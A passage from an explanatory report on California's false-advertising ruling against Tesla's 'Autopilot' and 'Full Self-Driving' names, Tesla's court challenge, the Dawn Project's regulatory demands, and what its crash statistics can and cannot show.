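Buyers who want money have to sue for themselves, and in those suits it matters much more who saw which statement. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court ruled this way because the customers had no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not find that the statement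 was true. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### The penalty

Cox proposed to suspend both of Tesla's California licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian" and said that its car factory in Fremont and its 60 shops and galleries in the state employed more than 33,000 people. California is also Tesla's largest American market. The company registered more than 135,000 new cars there in the first nine months of 2025, about 11% of its deliveries worldwide.

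The DMV rarely penalises a manufacturer so severely. In 2023 it took away the licence of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business, but only after one of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cox justified Tesla's suspension by writing that, without it, the DMV had "no reason" to expect that Tesla would change the name "Autopilot" or stop misleading the public. Her inference was reasonable, because Tesla had kept the name for more than four years after the DMV's investigation began.

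The DMV reduced the penalty in two ways. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so the Fremont factory could stay open. It kept the sales suspension but would impose it only if Tesla did nothing about "Autopilot". Steve Gordon, the department's director, told reporters he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance".

The DMV announced that Tesla had 60 days to act, while press reports said that the suspension was on hold for 90. Both seem to be correct, since Insurance Journal reported a 90-day stay and also a deadline of 14 February 2026, 60 days after the decision, for Tesla to appeal or go to court. Tesla apparently had until mid-February to respond, and its sales would have stopped in mid-March if it had not. Petrow-Cohen's *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* describes the whole 90 days as time for correcting the advertising, which is probably a simplification.

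### Why Tesla had to give up only "Autopilot"

Tesla could avoid the suspension by confirming in writing that it had stopped using the name "Autopilot" for driver assistance, or by confirming that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. The second option would have made the name accurate, but Tesla had no such car to offer customers.

The DMV demanded nothing further about "Full Self-Driving", even though Cox had judged that name more severely. Gordon explained that the department had narrowed its focus because Tesla had changed FSD during the proceedings. Sometime after the amended accusation of November 2023, Tesla had replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It had not changed "Autopilot", so that was the violation still going on when the DMV decided the case.

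This explains the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the DMV's 2022 argument that contradicting a false claim doesn't cure it. "Supervised" is also a disclaimer that contradicts the words before it, though it works better than the old ones because it is part of the name, so buyers see it whenever they see the claim. Cox noted the new wording and said it would be no burden for Tesla to go further and make clear that its cars do not drive themselves, but the DMV chose not to require that. The DMV's acceptance of the new name is an enforcement decision, and it supports Tesla less than a judge's finding that "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is accurate would.

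In January 2026 Tesla discontinued "Autopilot" in the United States and Canada, though it only had to rename it. It also ended outright sales of FSD, which had cost $8,000. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

The DMV's notice dealt only with the two names and did not assess how safely the cars drive, but some coverage made it sound broader. ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reported that, according to the regulators, Tesla had stopped misleading drivers about the safety of its cars.

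### Tesla's lawsuit

By then Tesla had already asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set the DMV's order aside, in a petition dated 13 February 2026. The case number is 26STCP00629, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla calls the order "deeply flawed" and says it "wrongfully and baselessly" labels the company a false advertiser, according to Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

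Tesla sued one day before its time for seeking court review ran out, and four days before the DMV confirmed that it had complied with the decision. Changing its marketing protected its sales, but the finding would have stood unless Tesla challenged it, and the dates suggest that this is why it sued. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* instead finds it contradictory that Tesla complied and then sued. The article is more persuasive about why the finding matters to Tesla. An official ruling that it advertised self-driving falsely is unhelpful when the company faces lawsuits over Autopilot crashes and wants investors to believe in its driverless taxis.

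Tesla repeats its argument about the DMV's long silence. Its more promising argument is that the department never proved consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel. Courts normally decide petitions of this kind on the evidence the agency already had, so the surveys from the 2025 hearing will probably matter. One came from Tesla's own polling expert, and Electrek reports that about a third of the buyers in it were at least partly confused by the names.

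Tesla could reply that most buyers understood the names. That would be a serious argument about "Autopilot", because Cox found that name misleading but not false, and how people understand an ambiguous word is good evidence of whether it misleads them. The argument would be much weaker for "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the law prohibits untrue statements as well as misleading ones, and a statement can be untrue even if no customer believes it. Tesla would have to persuade the court that this name was not a false statement about the car, after its own lawyer said at the hearing that the car could not drive itself.

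If Tesla wins, it could clear its record but might still be unable to bring back "Autopilot" in California, because SB 1398 would apply to any new advertising. The DMV has said it will defend the decision in court. No ruling on the petition appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

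## What has the Dawn Project said since the ruling, and is it right?

Dan O'Dowd and the Dawn Project have made no known comment on the DMV's December 2025 decision, its notice two months later that Tesla had complied, or Tesla's lawsuit. Since then the group has asked lawmakers to regulate FSD itself, whatever Tesla calls it. The group is right that Tesla still presents FSD as self-driving and that FSD faces lighter rules than driverless cars. Its figure of 59 deaths is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how often the software causes a fatal crash or whether human drivers would have done better.

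The Dawn Project issued no press releases on the distribution service GlobeNewswire between 8 July 2025 and 30 April 2026, and the April release doesn't mention the DMV's case. O'Dowd may have responded on social media. In the weeks before the decision, O'Dowd (2025) posted on Bluesky almost daily, sharing videos of FSD making mistakes and calling for a ban. On 22 November he cited the California DMV, but only for its rule that drivers must slow down for stopped emergency vehicles, which he said FSD had tried to break in all four tests. These posts and releases don't show whether he welcomed the decision or thought it too weak.

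### Testimony to the State Senate

Robert O'Dowd, a member of the Dawn Project, not Dan O'Dowd, testified for the group before the State Senate's Transportation Committee on 24 March 2026. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026), he asked that any software that controls a vehicle meet the disclosure standards for Level 4, and that companies promptly fix known defects in steering and braking software or disable the software.

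Neither request was about names. Dillon Angulo, who survived a 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida that killed his girlfriend, told the senators that this was "not a branding issue". He complained that Tesla's marketing suggested full autonomy, but said that labels don't matter if the car fails to brake for a person.

Robert O'Dowd argued that a car belongs at Level 4 if it can follow a route while the driver's hands are off the wheel, though he added that FSD would probably be "very incapable" as a Level 4 system. His test leaves out who has to watch the road. His argument is stronger as one about regulation. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, told the same hearing that people grow complacent with automation. If she is right, a rule that relies on the driver's attention protects other road users less than it seems to.

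Ariel Wolf, the lawyer for a trade association of autonomous-vehicle companies, wanted to keep the existing definition of an autonomous car. He said that a car whose driver must stay attentive is not autonomous "regardless of how it's described or marketed". He is right about the definition, although Tesla doesn't belong to his association and its members have an obvious interest in keeping Tesla's crashes separate from their own safety record.

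### The three demands

On 30 April The Dawn Project (2026) delivered a report on FSD to NHTSA and members of Congress. It made three demands of them and the California legislature.

The first is to close what the group calls the "Level 2 loophole". California requires permits for autonomous vehicles but doesn't class Level 2 systems as autonomous, so Tesla can put FSD in customers' cars without a permit. Miguel Acosta, who runs the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, described the permit rules at the March hearing. Companies that test with a safety driver must carry $5 million of insurance, report collisions within ten days and file annual reports on how often the system disengaged. Before the public can use the cars, the DMV must also find that they are safe.

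The effect of closing the loophole would depend on which of these rules California extended to Level 2. If it extended only the reporting rules, Tesla would have to disclose more but could keep selling FSD. If it extended the permit rules, Tesla would have to show that FSD was safe as an autonomous system, and by Robert O'Dowd's account it would probably fail. California would then be keeping FSD off the road until somebody proved it safe, as Dan O'Dowd asked in 2023. The April release covers reporting and liability, which suggests the milder option.

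Dan O'Dowd exaggerates in the release when he says the Level 2 designation allows Tesla "to avoid liability for the deaths" its software causes. The same release mentions Neima Benavides, "the successful plaintiff" in a lawsuit over the Florida crash. Tesla lost that case at trial despite calling the system driver assistance, though it has appealed.

The second demand is that companies register an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the software may operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. The DMV already requires this of companies that test without a driver. Tesla lists difficult conditions in its owner's manual and leaves the driver to deal with them. Cummings wanted a stricter rule that would bar driver-assistance systems from operating in conditions they were not explicitly designed for.

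The third demand is for real-time crash reports. A federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but the government relaxed the rules in 2025. According to ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements for vehicles with Level 2 assisted driving* (2025), manufacturers now have five days to report. They can also leave out a crash in which the car needed towing if nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag inflated and the car hit no pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Associated Press' *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules* notes that this exception applies only to Level 2 systems, which supports the Dawn Project's complaint about lighter treatment.

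Five days is still half the time California gives companies testing autonomous cars, so Tesla's deadline is comparatively strict. Angulo's testimony suggests that access to the data matters more than the deadline. He said Tesla told the Florida Highway Patrol that the data on the car's computer was corrupted. His side got the data only when a hacker recovered it, and it showed that the car had detected the stop sign and the pedestrians.

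All three demands go further than the DMV's order or SB 1398, which Dan O'Dowd praised in 2023. They would apply even if Tesla chose an accurate name.

### What became of SB 1246

Senator Dave Cortese, who chaired the March hearing, was promoting his own bill, SB 1246. His office's press release about the hearing, *Senator Dave Cortese Puts Autonomous Vehicle Industry on Notice* (2026), quotes Robert O'Dowd on the 59 deaths and presents the bill as part of an effort at "closing loopholes". SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect in July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026).

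The new law leaves the Level 2 loophole open because it covers autonomous vehicles, not Level 2 systems. It mostly deals with driverless fleets obstructing emergency services. Companies will have to base their remote drivers in the United States, send technicians to crashes and give the DMV quarterly data on response times. Cortese's main example was a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Even the version he introduced in February, summarised in LegiList's *SB 1246* (2026), concerned sensor data from autonomous technology, which had to be kept for at least the 45 seconds before and after a collision.

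Tesla opposed the bill anyway, perhaps because it wants to run driverless taxis. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) listed Tesla as an opponent in July and did not list the Dawn Project on either side. California has adopted none of the group's three demands for FSD in customers' cars.

### Does Tesla still market FSD as fully autonomous?

In the April release, Dan O'Dowd says Tesla continues "to relentlessly market" FSD (Supervised) "as fully autonomous". Taken literally, this is wrong, given Tesla's disclaimers and the word "Supervised" in the name.

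But Tesla doesn't always use the whole name. Early in 2026, a Tesla software update changed the "Autopilot" heading in the car's main menu to "Self-Driving". Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Tesla described the change as purely textual. That spring, Tesla redesigned what S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla launches Spring Update 2026 software with ‘Hey Grok’ and more* calls a "Self-Driving subscription app". The new menu heading is much closer than "Autopilot" to "Full Self-Driving Capability", the name that Juliet Cox, the judge in the DMV's case, had criticised more severely.

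A menu matters less than an advertisement, because most people see it only after they have bought the car. It could still cause Tesla trouble under SB 1398, whose ban on misleading names isn't limited to marketing. O'Dowd's claim would have been well supported if he had said that Tesla markets FSD as self-driving and often leaves out the qualification.

The full name, which the California DMV accepted, is harder to judge. Adding "Supervised" resolves Cox's main objection, because the name no longer implies that the car can drive without a person. But buyers can't tell from it how closely they must supervise. Someone supervising a "full self-driving" car might think it enough to look up now and then, which Tesla's instructions don't allow. The new name is probably misleading but not flatly false, which is roughly what Cox concluded about "Autopilot".

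### The name Tesla uses in Europe

Tesla already has a clearer name for the same product, "Tesla Assisted Driving". It adopted the name in China in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD ‘Tesla Assisted Driving’ in China* (2026) called it "a more truthful name". Tesla began using it on its European websites on 8 October, after the German criticism. Schock (2026), in *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“*, found no confirmed change to the software. The system still lacked approval in Germany, and he did not expect a vote on EU-wide approval before December.

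"Assisted driving" means that a person drives and the car helps, which is also how the law treats Level 2. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" implies that the car drives and a person supervises. Since Tesla can sell the product as "assisted driving" in two large markets, it would struggle to argue that it needs the "Full Self-Driving" name to describe the product to Americans. The change also supports Cox's view that clearer marketing would be no burden.

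Germany got more than California partly because Tesla wanted German support for quick approval across Europe, which Germany promised after obtaining the new name, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l’arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026). In the United States car makers certify their own vehicles, and California requires no permit for Level 2, so Tesla never had to ask the state to approve FSD. If the state had closed that loophole, it could have made an accurate name a condition of approval. The DMV could bargain with Tesla's licences in December 2025, but it did so only to get rid of "Autopilot".

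### What the 59 deaths can show

In the April release, Dan O'Dowd says, "Fifty-nine people have been killed in crashes involving Tesla's self-driving software." The release also cites 3,069 crashes since 2021. Both numbers come from crash reports that manufacturers send to NHTSA. Robert O'Dowd told the senators that the deaths involved both FSD and Autopilot. They therefore can't all be counted against FSD, although the Dawn Project used the total to introduce a report about FSD.

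The total also does not show what caused the crashes. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so the count can include crashes that another driver caused, or that the Tesla's driver caused after taking over. It may miss some deaths, too, since a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data.

At the March hearing, Tony Strickland, the committee's vice chair, asked how the 59 deaths compared with other makers' records. Robert O'Dowd didn't have a comparable rate. He said Tesla accounted for most deaths in crashes involving Level 2 systems, and promised to send a precise figure. But Tesla could have the most deaths because its systems are worse or because people use them for many more miles. NHTSA can't tell which, because it doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far they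 travel. The figures are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

Tesla answers with its claim of seven times fewer collisions, and its chief financial officer has reportedly said that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a human. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these claims in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), which drew on a Reuters investigation. They wrote that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags inflated with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder accidents. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the much older average American car, and counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on in the last five seconds. These choices all make FSD look safer, so Tesla's figures don't refute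 the Dawn Project's claims, though the death count doesn't prove them either.

The group's road tests are better evidence about cause. In June 2025 it drove a Tesla using FSD past a stopped school bus in Austin eight times, and reported that the car hit a child-sized mannequin every time without braking or alerting the driver. The Dawn Project staged the demonstration with Tesla Takedown, a protest campaign against the company, so an independent repeat would be useful. The group modelled the test on a 2023 crash in North Carolina that badly injured a child, but Robert O'Dowd said that the Tesla in that crash was running Autopilot.

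The report also claims that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash about four times as often as the average human driver, even with safety monitors on board. In November 2025, Dan O'Dowd counted seven crashes in 300,000 miles, or one every 43,000. That rate is worrying for supervised cars, but seven crashes are too few to measure it precisely, and human drivers leave many minor bumps unreported.

Real-time reporting would give the public these counts sooner, but without the mileage needed to interpret them. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose the miles driven, the number of vehicles, the severity of each crash and the data behind any safety claim they advertise. Those disclosures would do more to show whether FSD is safe than any of the Dawn Project's three demands.
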